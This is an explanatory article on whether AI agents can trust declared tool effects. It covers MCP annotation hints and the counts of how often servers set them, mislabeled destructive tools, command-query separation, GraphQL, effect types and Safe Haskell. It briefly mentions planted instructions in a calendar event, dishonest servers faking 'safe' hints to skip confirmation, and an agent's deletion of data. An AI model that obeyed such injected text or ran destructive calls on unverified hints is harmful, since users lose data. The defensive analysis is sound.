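When developers reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's two creators, thought the hints would be very useful if clients could trust them, but wondered what a client could do with a flag it knew to be unreliable. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. He included even `title`, a display name in the same object, though he thought ignoring annotations mattered most for fields about what a tool does.

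The specification settled on a compromise, which the protocol's maintainers describe in their March post. Every field is a hint, clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give them. The schema's wording is closer to Hosmer's view because, under it, clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

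Hosmer's rule has little downside for a client that follows the defaults. Every default is already the most cautious value, so a hint can change what the client does only by making it less cautious, and a dishonest server would set exactly those hints. The hints that such a server has no reason to fake, such as `destructiveHint: true`, only match what the client already assumes.

If a client normally runs calls without asking, however, `destructiveHint: true` could make it stop and ask. An attacker gains nothing by adding a false warning to a tool, so the client could safely accept warnings from any server while ignoring untrusted servers' claims that a tool is safe. Taken literally, the schema's rule forbids this too, which seems like a mistake.

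The compromise also doesn't specify how a client should decide which servers to trust. A company that runs its own servers behind a login has good reason to trust them. But according to the maintainers, most clients trust any server that a user has installed. Under that policy, the warning about untrusted servers rarely applies, because agents mostly call servers that someone installed. And even a well-known company can mislabel a tool by accident.

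### What the maintainers expect of hints

The maintainers list four uses for hints. The most common, they say, is helping a client decide when to ask for confirmation. Hints can also support different policies for internal and unknown servers. They can help users understand a tool without running it, though in March no client let users filter tools by hint or displayed the hints in its approval prompts (GitHub's read-only mode came closest). Finally, hints can be inputs to a policy engine, a program that applies rules such as blocking open-world tools once a session has read private data. Such an engine can tolerate some wrong hints if it checks them against other signals.

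The post also describes the limits of hints. They are fixed text attached to a tool, so they can't stop a model from obeying instructions that an attacker has planted in a calendar event. They also don't describe the risk of combining several tools. Anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data should use network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach.

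The maintainers propose asking whether each new annotation is a hint or a contract. They argue that an annotation that is useful only when true belongs in the access rules or the software that runs the tool, where it can be enforced. `readOnlyHint` does badly on this test, because the post's example of its use is a client skipping the confirmation dialog, which is safe only if the hint is true.

Few open-source clients use the hints as the post describes. Of the 41 that Yao and colleagues traced, 32 had no approval step by default, and seven asked for approval before ordinary calls. Codex CLI was the only one that generally used the hints to decide whether to ask, and the remaining client left that decision to a language model. In 39 of the 41, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing, because the client either asked anyway or never asked. Closed products may use hints more, as Copilot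 does with `readOnlyHint`.

Some server developers assume that clients ask for approval before destructive tool calls. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". But 25 of the 41 clients were applications, and 16 of those had no approval step in a default setup. A user who connects the QGIS server to one of those 16, with default settings on both, gets no prompt from the server or the client.

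### What has changed since March 2026

The protocol's latest revision came out on July 28, 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the four hints or their defaults, and the protocol's current draft still has the same warning about untrusted servers. In March, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, including `secretHint` and `unsafeOutputHint`. The charter of the protocol's interest group on annotations lists six. The group is also considering whether a server should be able to annotate a tool's response or set annotations at run time. Either would help with a tool such as `execute_sql`, which a single fixed hint can't describe because it may read or delete depending on its input.

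Three other changes in the July revision affect the hints indirectly:

- If the connection breaks while a server is responding, the client can no longer resume the response and must send the request again under a new ID. The server can't use that ID to recognize the repeat, so a client that retries automatically depends more on `idempotentHint` to avoid duplicates.
- Requests over HTTP must now carry headers with the protocol method and the name of the tool. A security filter can therefore distinguish `get-budgets` from `charge-budget` without reading the body, although both still use POST.
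- A server must state how long clients may keep its list of tools, which is five minutes in the `get_weather` example. If a developer corrects a wrong hint, some clients may go on using the old one until that time is up.

### How many tools carry hints

Two counts from the summer of 2026 measured how often servers set the hints. For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot on July 27 of the official MCP registry, a public list of servers. They requested a list of tools from all 9,234 servers with a remote address, and 4,838 servers returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. They recorded the hints without calling any of the tools.

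One publisher, pipeworx-io, ran 1,274 of the servers and supplied 45% of the tools, all with all four hints set. The results look very different without it:

| Share of tools | All tools | Without the dominant publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| `destructiveHint` set, to either value | 65.8% | about 38% |
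| `destructiveHint` set, but `readOnlyHint` is true | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| `destructiveHint` set on a tool not marked read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| `destructiveHint: true` on a tool not marked read-only | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The 38% follows from the other figures, because the publisher set the hint on all 44,227 of its tools. The rates for `readOnlyHint`, `idempotentHint` and `openWorldHint` must each lie between the share of tools with all four hints and the share with at least one. Each rate is therefore between 62% and 74% for all tools, and between 30% and 53% excluding the publisher's tools.

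Trofimov and Novikov conclude that a field's presence is weak evidence that anyone chose its value. One combination of hints (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent, open-world) appears on 39.9% of all tools, but on only 7.3% when one publisher's tools are excluded. So about 80% of that publisher's tools have identical hints, which probably come from a template. The hints may still be correct, since a company that offers hundreds of lookup services would need the same values on most of them. But an agent can't tell from the hints whether the template is correct or careless.

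The 65.8% figure for `destructiveHint` overstates how much information the hint provides. Most of the tools that set it are marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Of the tools it applies to, about three quarters are marked as only adding things. Given how the schema defines "destructive", some of these tools may well send messages or spend money.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 that users install on their own computers and that are published through npm, the main distribution service for JavaScript packages. He tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. Of the 400, 195 ran, 150 failed to start properly, 53 needed credentials, and two were no longer available.

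The 195 servers in the random sample offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, 41.5% of tools had none, so a study of only popular servers will overstate coverage. Of the 194 servers in the random sample that offered any tools, 72 annotated all of them and 122 annotated none.

The two counts complement each other because they barely overlap. The census includes only servers that agents reach over the internet, and the random sample includes only servers that run locally. By Afsar's count, about 5% of registered servers offer both forms. The comparable rates of missing hints are 47.2% for remote tools, excluding the dominant publisher, and 58.8% for local tools. An agent that encounters an unfamiliar tool therefore has roughly an even chance of finding no hints. Neither count covers local servers distributed in other ways, such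 as Python packages. A third count, in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools (18%).

A missing hint mostly shows that the developer didn't use annotations, because most developers in the random sample who skipped one tool skipped all of them. If a developer had annotated every read-only tool and skipped the rest, an agent could take a missing hint as a sign that the tool writes.

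### Comparing hints with code

These counts don't measure whether the hints are true. No study appears to have compared all four hints with what the code does across a broad sample of tools. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) makes such a comparison for tools' written descriptions, but not for their hints.

Part of the study by Yao and colleagues comes closest to a test. They sampled 1,000 code repositories from the registry and used a rule-based program to pick out tools that might be destructive. Two language models from different companies then classified 366 of these tools based on their code, with a third model settling disagreements. The models classified 269 as destructive, meaning that a call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two people checked 60 of the tools and mostly agreed, though they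 found some of the actions reversible or harmless.

An estimated 70% of destructive tools had neither a destructive hint nor their own confirmation step, and another 20% had only the hint. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 43% to 88% and 6% to 44%. A missing hint does no harm if the client applies the cautious default, but few clients do.

Labeling a destructive tool as safe is the more serious error. About 5% of the destructive tools the program found were labeled read-only or non-destructive and had no effective confirmation. The true share is higher, because one of the program's rules selects tools that are labeled destructive, and these are unlikely to be mislabeled. When the researchers added destructive tools that the program had missed, the share rose to at least 10.6%. Some of these labels may be correct under the schema. For example, a tool that sends email may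 be labeled non-destructive because it only adds messages.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a reassuring hint lowers the chance that a tool is destructive. In 40 repositories that the researchers reviewed in full, 319 of 1,519 tools (21%) were destructive. If 10.6% of those carry a reassuring hint, they make up about 2% of all tools. In the census without the dominant publisher, at least 34% of tools carry one. About 6% of the tools with a reassuring hint would therefore be destructive, compared with 21% of all tools, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1/4. The estimate combines two different samples of servers and could easily be off by a factor of two. It also assumes that misleading hints come from ordinary carelessness, not from a dishonest server.

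Yao and colleagues also calculated the effect of having every client ask the user before calling any tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive. They paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications. The call currently runs without anyone's approval in 60.7% of these pairs, and the rule would cut that to 5.4%. But it would also cause many more false alarms. Among tools that the program had picked out but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

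## Separating commands from queries

A tool annotation describes an operation's effects in a separate field. Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, wanted programmers to make such a field unnecessary by writing every routine to either change something or answer a question, but never both. In his lecture slides, he defines a command as a routine that "does something but does not return a result", and a query as one that "returns a result but does not change the state".

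Where programmers follow this principle, a caller can tell commands from queries by whether they return anything. Fowler (2005) calls the return type "the give-away" in *Command Query Separation*. The return type doesn't help an agent much, because almost every web API or agent tool returns something, even if only a confirmation that it deleted a record.

### Meyer's reasons

Meyer wanted programmers to reason about code as they do about mathematics, where equal expressions can replace each other. For any integer i, for example, i + i equals 2 × i. But C programs often read input with a function like `getint()`, which returns the next number and moves past it. `getint() + getint()` reads two numbers and adds them, so it usually doesn't equal `2 * getint()`, which reads one number and doubles it. Bamford (2020) quotes Meyer's complaint that C had raised functions with side effects "to the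 status of an institution".

Fowler's more practical reason is that programmers can add queries anywhere and reorder them much more confidently than they can commands. An agent that knows which operations are queries benefits in the same way, because it can explore an unfamiliar system freely before running its first command.

### Concrete and abstract state

*Object-Oriented Software Construction*, Meyer's book, allows a query to save its result to answer faster next time, though the principle taken literally would forbid this. A query may change an object's concrete state, which is everything stored in its fields, but not its abstract state, which is what callers can learn through its public queries. If a call takes the object from concrete state s to s′, it counts as a query only if q(s′) = q(s) for every public query q. Fowler makes the same distinction when he says that the rule applies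 only to "observable state".

Meyer's test for a query differs from HTTP's test for a safe method. A GET request that adds one to a page's view counter is safe in HTTP, but under Meyer's rule it is a query only if no public operation reports the count.

Meyer's test can also be used to decide which parts of the state to compare when classifying a call, a choice that affected the results of CAREFUL-Bench. But the test covers only what the object's own queries reveal, so a routine that emails a customer and keeps no record of it would pass. An agent therefore has to count other systems and people as part of the state.

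### Pop, next and other hard cases

Several common operations return a value and change something at once:

| Operation | What it returns | What it changes | Separated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pop` on a stack | the top item | removes the item | `top` to read, `pop` to remove |
| `next` on an iterator | the next item | moves forward | `item` to read, `forth` to move |
| Random number generator | a number | its internal position | the same as for an iterator |
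| Test-and-set | the old value of a flag | turns the flag on | unsafe without a lock |
| Lazy loading | a value | stores the value on first use | not needed |

A random number generator breaks the rule even though its internal position is hidden from callers, because a second call returns a different answer. Lazy loading, in which an object fetches a value only when it is first requested, follows the rule as long as callers get the same value they would have got without it. But if the object fetches the value from a service that charges per lookup, the first request still costs money.

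Splitting test-and-set into a query and a command can cause conflicts over a shared resource. Test-and-set reads a flag and turns it on in one step, so a program that finds the flag off has claimed the resource. With a separate query and command, two programs can both see that the flag is off and then both turn it on. C2 Wiki's *Command Query Separation* raises this as a general objection, because a query followed by a command is not a single step unless callers add a lock outside the object, which is error-prone. Two agents that each check whether a hotel room is free before booking it have the same problem. A single operation that books the room only if it is free, and returns whether it succeeded, is safer, although it breaks Meyer's rule.

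Fowler follows the rule where he can but makes an exception for `pop`. He agrees with Meyer that programmers can do without it, but finds it too useful to give up. C2 Wiki notes that an accurate name for `pop` would be something like `removeAndReturnLastElement`. For iterators, Fowler would prefer separate methods for reading and advancing.

Fluent C++'s *Why You Should Separate Commands from Queries* uses `pop` to argue for separation. In C++, a `pop` that returned the item it removed from the stack could lose that item if copying it to the caller failed. An agent that takes messages from a queue runs a similar risk if the server removes a message and the reply gets lost. If reading and removing are separate calls, the agent can read the message, act on it, and then remove it.

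Programmers can often split an operation that seems to need to both change state and return data into a command and a query. ploeh blog's *How can you adhere to Command Query Separation if your Domain Model* (2015) considers exam software in which looking at a hint has to change the student's record, and adds a command that unlocks the hint before a query reads it. Creating a record is harder to split if the server assigns its ID, because the caller wants the ID back. ploeh blog's *cqs versus server generated ids* (2014) notes that a program may not need the ID until seconds or minutes later, when a query can fetch it, though the post doesn't recommend designing all code this way.

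CQRS (command query responsibility segregation) has a similar name to command-query separation but is a much larger design decision. Microsoft describes it as implementing commands and queries separately instead of making both use one data model. A system can separate its commands from its queries while keeping a single model. In a CQRS system, the data for queries is often updated a little later than the data for commands, so an agent that checks its own write too soon may not find it.

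### GraphQL

GraphQL, the query language the PocketOS agent used to send its deletion, has this separation built in. The latest edition of its specification came out in September 2025, the first since October 2021 (Byron, 2025, *Announcing the September 2025 Edition of the GraphQL Specification*). The working draft defines a query as "a read-only fetch" and a mutation as "a write followed by a fetch". A third type, the subscription, delivers data as events happen. GraphQL keeps only the half of Meyer's rule that bars queries from writing, since its mutations also return data.

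A server publishes a schema that lists the available fields, with the mutations separate. The hotel's booking system might have this one:

```graphql
type Query {
  bookings(guest: String): [Booking]
}
type Mutation {
  purgeBookings(before: String!): Int
}
```

An agent can't run `purgeBookings` by labeling it a query, because the server looks up a query's fields under `Query`, and `purgeBookings` isn't there. The server's developer therefore decides which keyword each operation needs, and the server enforces that choice.

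Nothing checks whether the developer chose correctly. The specification requires every field except a mutation's top-level fields to be idempotent and free of side effects. But GraphQL's *Mutations* acknowledges that "technically any field resolver could be implemented to cause a data write" (a resolver is the code that produces a field's value). If the hotel's developer had put `purgeBookings` under `Query`, it would still delete bookings. As with HTTP's QUERY method, developers have little reason to mislabel a write this way, because a mutation is no harder to call than a query. The query keyword is probably better evidence than GET that a request only reads data.

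Eldredge describes a popular pattern that breaks the rule in a milder way. Developers group mutations, so that `createUser` and `deleteUser` sit inside a field called `users`. An agent still has to write `mutation` first, which signals that the request can have side effects. But GraphQL guarantees sequential execution only for top-level mutations, and the server may run the nested ones in parallel. An agent that deletes a user and creates a replacement in one such request can't rely on the deletion happening first.

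A GraphQL mutation with several top-level fields can partly succeed. If an agent deletes two records in one request and the second deletion fails, GraphQL has no built-in way to restore the first. The agent therefore shouldn't take an error in the reply to mean that nothing changed.

The HTTP method gives less information than the keyword. According to GraphQL's *Serving over HTTP*, servers must accept POST for both queries and mutations, and may accept GET only for queries. That rule is in a separate specification that is still a draft. Responder, a Python web framework, used to break it by running mutations sent by GET. An attacker could use such a request as the address of an image on a web page, and a logged-in user's browser would send it when loading the page. The framework now rejects these requests with error 405.

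Most GraphQL lookups are sent by POST, so a client that asks for confirmation before every POST will ask about them too. It could avoid this by reading the GraphQL text in the request, but it would need a proper parser to tell queries from mutations. The JSON field that holds the text is named `query` even when the text contains a mutation. A simple query can omit the `query` keyword, and one request can contain both a query and a mutation, with another JSON field selecting which one runs.

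The `mutation` keyword also doesn't distinguish mild writes from serious ones. Liking a story and deleting a production volume are both mutations, so the agent has to judge how serious a write is from the field's name and description.

### The idempotency_level option

Protocol Buffers, Google's format for describing data and services, lets a developer declare a method's side effects with an option called `idempotency_level`:

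```proto
service Hotel {
  rpc FindBookings(Search) returns (BookingList) {
    option idempotency_level = NO_SIDE_EFFECTS;
  }
}
```

Protobuf's *class IdempotencyLevel* lists three values. `NO_SIDE_EFFECTS` corresponds to a safe method in HTTP and implies that the method is idempotent. `IDEMPOTENT` means that the method may have side effects but is safe to repeat. The default is `IDEMPOTENCY_UNKNOWN`. None of the values means "changes something and is unsafe to repeat", so a risky method has the default value whether its developer thought about the risk or had never heard of the option.

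Software acts on the option without verifying it. Connect, a set of libraries for calling such services, treats a request as free of side effects if the developer has marked its method that way, according to Connect's protocol reference. Connect's *Get Requests and Caching* explains that the server then accepts GET for the method. If the caller also turns GET on, browsers and proxies can cache the replies. A comment in Connect's *idempotency_level.go* adds that the option's value can determine whether a request is safe to retry.

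If a developer copied the option from `FindBookings` to a method that purges bookings, Connect would let callers purge by GET. Support for GET would therefore add no evidence, beyond the option itself, that the method has no side effects. A wrong option also does more damage than a wrong comment would, because caches and retry code may act on it before any person or model reads it.

### Names as declarations

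Most operation names contain a verb. Programmers expect `get`, `is` and `find` to introduce queries, and `set` and `delete` to introduce commands. These expectations are based on custom, so Høst and Østvold, in *The Programmer's Lexicon, Volume I*, worked out what the verbs in Java method names mean from how programmers use them.

In *Debugging Method Names*, Høst and Østvold (2009) then searched for methods whose behavior doesn't fit their names. They analyzed 1,090,982 methods from 100 Java applications and libraries. For each common naming pattern, such as names starting with `contains`, a program recorded how often methods returned a value, wrote to a field, contained a loop and so on. When nearly all methods with a pattern behaved alike, the program treated that behavior as a rule and reported exceptions as "naming bugs".

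One of these bugs is in the build tool Ant, where `isCaching` turns caching on or off instead of reporting whether it is on. In another, from the database Derby, `setBinaryStream` is named as if it sets a value, but it creates an object and returns it. The program suggested a name starting with `open`.

In each application, between 0% and 5.17% of the methods covered by the rules had naming bugs. The highest figure comes from a small library in which about 15 methods broke a rule. In the development tool Eclipse, where the rules covered about 90,000 methods, the rate was 1.03%. Høst and Østvold checked 50 reported bugs by hand and disagreed with 30% of the reports, mostly because the methods were slightly complicated getters or contained logging code. If the same share of Eclipse's reports is wrong, its rate falls to about 0.7%.

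Arnaoudova, Di Penta and Antoniol (2015), in *Linguistic antipatterns*, defined 17 kinds of mismatch by hand instead of deriving them from common usage. Their detector examined 129,984 methods in ten Java and C++ projects. These are the results for some of the names an agent might rely on:

| Mismatch | Methods of this kind | Share with the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| A getter does more than return its field | 2,457 | 2.6% |
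| A `get` method returns nothing | 17,065 | 0.5% |
| A method named as a yes-or-no question doesn't answer it | 3,783 | 1.2% |
| An `is` method returns something other than yes or no | 3,307 | 7.4% |
| A `set` method returns a value | 5,855 | 10.9% |
| A `check` or `validate` method doesn't report the result | 896 | 69.3% |

In an earlier evaluation, 72% of the detector's reports were correct, so the true rates may be lower. If the same share of the 65 getter reports were correct, the count would fall to about 47, or 1.9% of getters. Lazy loading, in which a getter fills in an empty field, is an accepted exception.

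The last row includes many harmless methods, such as those that raise an error when a check fails and otherwise do nothing. But one of the examples, `checkCollision`, replaces an item's display name if it finds a clash. So an agent should be more careful with `check` and `validate` than their English meanings suggest.

### From method names to tool names

None of these percentages measures the share of `get` methods that change state. For Høst and Østvold, writing to a field is one of many behaviors that can break a rule, and a method that deletes a database row through another object may not write to any field. Their rules also come from majority usage, so if many `get` methods wrote to fields, the program would treat that as normal and not report it.

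Arnaoudova and colleagues' categories can miss writes too. Their examples include the method `isValid` because it returns a number instead of yes or no, but it also has a side effect. Once a waiting period has passed, `isValid` starts a new one and calls another object to check whether some data is still valid. Until the new period ends, it reports the data as valid without checking. A caller that gets "invalid" and immediately calls again can therefore get "valid", which Meyer's slogan rules out.

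The studies suggest that programmers in established projects mostly use common verbs in the usual way. An agent can therefore treat a verb like "get" as a sign that a write is less likely, but how much less is uncertain, because tools differ from methods inside a program. A Java getter usually reads one field of one object, while a tool called `get_report` may start a job, charge an account and store a file. However, developers may name tools more carefully than methods, because strangers will read the names.

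Names that suggest a read are probably less reliable than names that suggest a write. When Arnaoudova and colleagues asked 14 developers about mismatches in their own projects, the most common explanation was that the code had been consistent at first but later changed. A developer may well add a side effect to a `get` method and keep the name because other code already calls it. Developers seem to have less reason to make a `delete` method stop deleting. Neither study measured how often such changes happen.

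Many developers also tolerate getters that do more than their names suggest. Of 30 programmers who judged unfamiliar code, only 36% considered this poor practice, the lowest figure for any of the 17 kinds of mismatch. A tool called `get_next_task` that removes the task from a shared queue would therefore seem normal to many programmers. But an agent that calls it just to see what work is waiting would remove a task, and no other worker would receive it.

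## Programming languages whose types record effects

A name like `get_report` is only as reliable as the programmer who chose it, but a compiler can check a function's type. The type normally gives the kinds of values the function takes and returns. In some programming languages, it also records side effects, and the compiler rejects code that has side effects its type doesn't allow.

### Pure functions and IO

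Haskell is probably the best-known language of this kind. Here are the types of two invented functions:

```haskell
addTax     :: Int -> Int
emailGuest :: String -> IO ()
```

The double colon means "has the type". `addTax` takes a whole number and returns one. `emailGuest` takes some text, and `IO ()` means it may interact with the outside world and returns no useful value. A function without `IO` in its type is pure, meaning that it only computes a result from its arguments.

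If a programmer tries to send an email from inside `addTax`, the compiler rejects the program until the type changes to `Int -> IO Int`. Every function that runs `addTax` then needs `IO` in its type too, so an effect deep inside a program shows in the types of all the functions that call it, directly or indirectly. Haskell's compiler thus enforces a separation similar to the one between queries and commands that Meyer wanted programmers to keep by discipline.

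The absence of `IO` from a call's type is therefore strong evidence that the call has no side effects. But `IO` covers reading the clock as well as deleting a file, so its presence is only weak evidence of a write. Every tool that contacts a remote service needs `IO`, even if it only looks something up, so `IO` doesn't help an agent tell which of these tools write data.

### Inferring what code reads and writes

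*Polymorphic Effect Systems* (Lucassen and Gifford, 1988) proposed giving every expression in a program an effect as well as a type. The effect lists the regions of memory that the expression may allocate, read or write. A region is a set of memory locations that the programmer has grouped together, such as all of a hotel's room rates. Lucassen's doctoral thesis, *Types and Effects* (1987), explains that variable names would not work in place of regions because two names can refer to the same location, so code that seems to touch different data may touch the same data.

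Suppose a programmer has put the location `price` in a region called `rates`. This program returns the price of a room, after raising it by $5 if today is a holiday:

```lisp
(IF holiday
    (BEGIN (SET price (+ (GET price) 5))
           (GET price))
    (GET price))
```

The compiler works out the effect from the inside:

1. `(GET price)` reads a location in `rates`, so its effect is {READ rates}.
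2. Adding 5 has no effect of its own, so the sum also has the effect {READ rates}.
3. `SET` stores the sum in `price`, which makes the effect {READ rates, WRITE rates}.
4. `BEGIN` runs its parts in order, so its effect combines theirs and stays the same.
5. `IF` runs only one branch, but the compiler can't know which, so it combines the effects of the test and both branches. The test has no effect, and the result is {READ rates, WRITE rates}.

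An effect recorded in a type is an upper limit on what the program may do, so it can include a write even if the program usually only reads. *Polymorphic Effect System*, the slides by Bastin and Koukoutos (2015) on the 1988 paper, calls this a "conservative approximation". If its rules are sound, an effect system never misses a write to a region it tracks, but it sometimes reports writes that don't happen.

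A subroutine containing this program has the program's effects only when it is called, so its type records {READ rates, WRITE rates} as a latent effect. This lets the compiler track effects even when a program stores a subroutine or passes it to another one. In Lucassen's design, the programmer declares each subroutine's latent effect, and the compiler computes the actual effect and compares the two. *Polymorphic type region and effect inference*, by Talpin and Jouvelot, later studied how a compiler could determine types and effects automatically.

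Programming languages first recorded effects in types to make programs faster. Two expressions can safely run at the same time if neither writes to a region that the other reads or writes. The same rule applies to an agent that makes several calls in parallel, and Kovalenko and Redchych adopted it for EffectWorld, a simulated world in which each tool is declared pure, read, write or destructive.

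### Finer effects than IO

Leijen (2013), in *Koka*, described a language that replaces the single mark `IO` with a list of effects. These examples come from Leijen (2025), in *The Koka Programming Language*, the current guide:

| Function | Type | What the effect means |
|---|---|---|
| `sqr` | `(int) -> total int` | no effect at all |
| `divide` | `(int,int) -> exn int` | may raise an error |
| `turing` | `(tape) -> div int` | may never finish |
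| `print` | `(string) -> console ()` | may write to the screen |
| `rand` | `() -> ndet int` | may give a different answer each time |

Koka's compiler infers a function's effects, so the programmer doesn't have to declare them. In the 2013 version, adding a `print` statement to the squaring function `sqr` changes its type from `int → total int` to `int → io int`. A function that may raise an error and may never finish has both effects, written `⟨exn, div⟩`. Haskell's types record neither of these, so a "pure" Haskell function can still crash or run forever. An agent that calls one won't change any data, but it may wait a long time for an answer.

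Koka's types leave out effects that no caller could observe. In Leijen's example, a function computes Fibonacci numbers by repeatedly overwriting two variables. Both variables exist only while the function runs, so the compiler gives it the effect `total`. Meyer's distinction between concrete and abstract state also leaves out unobservable effects, but in Koka the compiler proves that nothing escapes the function.

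When a function takes another function as an argument, the outer function's effect can depend on the one it receives. Koka's `map` applies a given function to each item in a list and has exactly the same effect as that function, so a fixed annotation can't describe the effect of `map`.

Few programmers use such languages. *Lightweight Polymorphic Effects*, by Rytz, Odersky and Haller, reports that Java's checked exceptions were then the only effect system in a widely used industrial language. Checked exceptions record the errors a method may raise but not whether it writes anything. The paper attributes this limited adoption to the wordiness of effect types. Koka's guide describes it as a research language that is not ready for production use.

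Haskell programmers can get some of the same precision in their own language. *The Marriage of Effects and Monads* (1999) showed that Talpin and Jouvelot's system carries over to monads, the construct behind `IO`. A programmer can define a type that permits only some of the actions `IO` does, and the systems for confining agents' code depend on such types.

### What a checked type leaves out

Suppose the hotel's developers used a language with an effect called `net` for using the network:

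```
findBookings  : (string) -> net list<booking>
purgeBookings : (string) -> net int
```

Both types are correct, and a compiler could verify them, but one function looks up bookings and the other deletes them. The compiler can establish that the program sends a request, but not what the server does with it, because that happens outside the program.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with a simulated airline in which agents received typed functions instead of ordinary tools. `cancelReservation` takes a reservation ID as text and returns a reservation, while `searchDirectFlight` takes two places and a date, all as text, and returns a list of flights. The first cancels a customer's booking and the second only searches, but the types don't show this difference, so an agent has to infer it from the functions' names.

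A developer could define a separate effect for deletions and attach it to `purgeBookings`. The compiler would then ensure that every function that calls `purgeBookings`, directly or indirectly, has this effect too. But it could not check that the developer had attached the effect to the right function. A checked type is therefore correct only if developers have correctly declared what the basic operations do.

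An agent that calls a remote tool also can't see the tool's types or confirm that a compiler checked them, even if the developers wrote the tool in Haskell.

### Loopholes in Haskell

Haskell has a function that removes the `IO` mark:

```haskell
unsafePerformIO :: IO a -> a
```

Haskell's `unsafePerformIO` takes an action that may affect the outside world and presents its result as an ordinary value. *Safe Haskell*, a 2012 paper by Terei, Mazières and colleagues, shows what can go wrong with a function `f` that secretly adds the system time to its argument. If a program computes `f 3` once and adds the result to itself, the sum is always even. If it computes `f 3 + f 3`, the clock may have moved between the two calls, and the sum can be odd. If `f` were pure, the two sums would have to be equal. A programmer could hide a file deletion behind a pure type in the same way.

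Types can also fail to record effects in foreign code. A Haskell program can import a C function and give it a pure type, which is reasonable for `sin` but false for a function that writes to disk. The compiler accepts either type because it cannot check whether the C function has side effects.

Programmers have good reasons to use these features. For example, the standard library for handling strings of bytes changes memory internally to save time, though callers see only pure functions. Terei and colleagues therefore didn't ban the features. They extended GHC, the main Haskell compiler, to sort modules (files of code) into three classes:

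- **Safe** modules use no loopholes, and import only modules that the compiler accepts as trusted. The compiler checks both conditions. Foreign functions must have `IO` types.
- **Trustworthy** modules may use loopholes, but their authors assert that nobody can misuse the functions they offer.
- **Unsafe** modules are all the rest.

The "Trustworthy" label is another claim that the compiler, GHC, doesn't check. Its current guide, *Safe Haskell*, warns that any module can adopt the label. Users can tell GHC to accept it only from packages they have chosen to trust, but this option is off by default.

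To find out how much existing code qualified, Terei and colleagues compiled everything on Hackage, the main public collection of Haskell packages:

| Test | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Modules that GHC classed as Safe without any changes | 3,985 of 14,645 | 27% |
| Packages that compiled under the Safe language rules, with no limits on imports | 1,278 of 1,546 | 83% |

The 83% mostly shows how few packages needed the forbidden language extensions, since with no limits on imports a package could pass while using `unsafePerformIO`. The 27% is too low as a measure of safe code, because a harmless module fails if it imports one that nobody has labeled yet. According to HaskellWiki's *Safe Haskell*, Simon Marlow, one of the paper's authors, estimated that 99% of Hackage should be either Safe or Trustworthy. He reasoned that programmers normally use a loophole to build something safe on top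 of it.

None of these figures measures how often a pure type is false. The nearest count is the 33 packages, or about 2%, that failed because they imported foreign functions without `IO`, and many of those functions may have been pure, like `sin`. The figures are also from 2012. Terei and colleagues expected to lift the restriction that had caused the most failures, on Generalised Newtype Deriving, but the current guide still forbids that feature in Safe code.

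A Safe module can do anything that `IO` allows. Terei and colleagues note that someone could write a Safe program that deletes all the user's files. The label guarantees only that the program's type would include `IO`. To confine a program further, they define a type called `RIO` with two operations, reading a file and writing a file, which first check the file's path against a policy. A plugin that must be Safe and have type `RIO` can interact with the outside world only through these two operations.

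Compiling untrusted code is itself risky because, according to GHC's documentation, the code can start other programs during compilation. A system that compiles such code to check its types therefore needs to run the compiler in a sandbox. Safe Haskell also doesn't limit how much memory or processor time a program uses.

### Partly checked labels in PostgreSQL and Solidity

Some systems use a few fixed labels instead of full effect types, and only partly check them. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, developers can label how functions stored in the database behave. Solidity, a language for smart contracts (programs that run on Ethereum and similar blockchains), also has such labels.

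| Label | What it promises | What the system checks, and when | Where the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL `VOLATILE` (default) | nothing | nothing | – |
| PostgreSQL `STABLE` | no changes to the database; the same answer throughout one query | when the function runs, it may not directly use commands such as `DELETE` | it can call a `VOLATILE` function that deletes |
| PostgreSQL `IMMUTABLE` | no changes; the same answer forever | as for `STABLE` | as for `STABLE`; it can also read tables whose contents change |
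| Solidity `view` | no changes to the blockchain's state | the compiler rejects writes; calls from other contracts also fail at run time if they try to write | library functions lack the run-time check |
| Solidity `pure` | no changes, and no reading of state | the compiler rejects both; the run-time check covers only writes | a read that gets past the compiler succeeds |

Suppose the hotel's database has a function `purge_bookings`, labeled `VOLATILE`, and a function `count_old_bookings`, labeled `STABLE`. If someone adds a `DELETE` command to `count_old_bookings`, PostgreSQL raises an error the next time that command runs. If they add a call to `purge_bookings` instead, PostgreSQL allows the deletion. An effect system would have caught this, because the type of `count_old_bookings` would have included the effect of `purge_bookings`. PostgreSQL also can't inspect functions written in C,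 so those functions can do anything regardless of their label.

Even an agent that reads no labels can mistake a query that deletes data for one that only reads it. The query `SELECT purge_bookings('2020-01-01')` begins with the SQL keyword for retrieving data but deletes bookings. A filter that treats every `SELECT` as a read would let it through. Running the query in a read-only transaction is much safer, because PostgreSQL then refuses the deletion no matter which function attempts it.

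Solidity's check is stricter because it happens twice. The compiler looks for writes in the code, including calls to functions that lack the label. At run time, when one contract calls a `view` function in another, the call uses a special instruction that blocks any write, even one the compiler missed. Solidity also counts more things as changes than HTTP does. A `view` function may not send money or even record an event in the blockchain's log.

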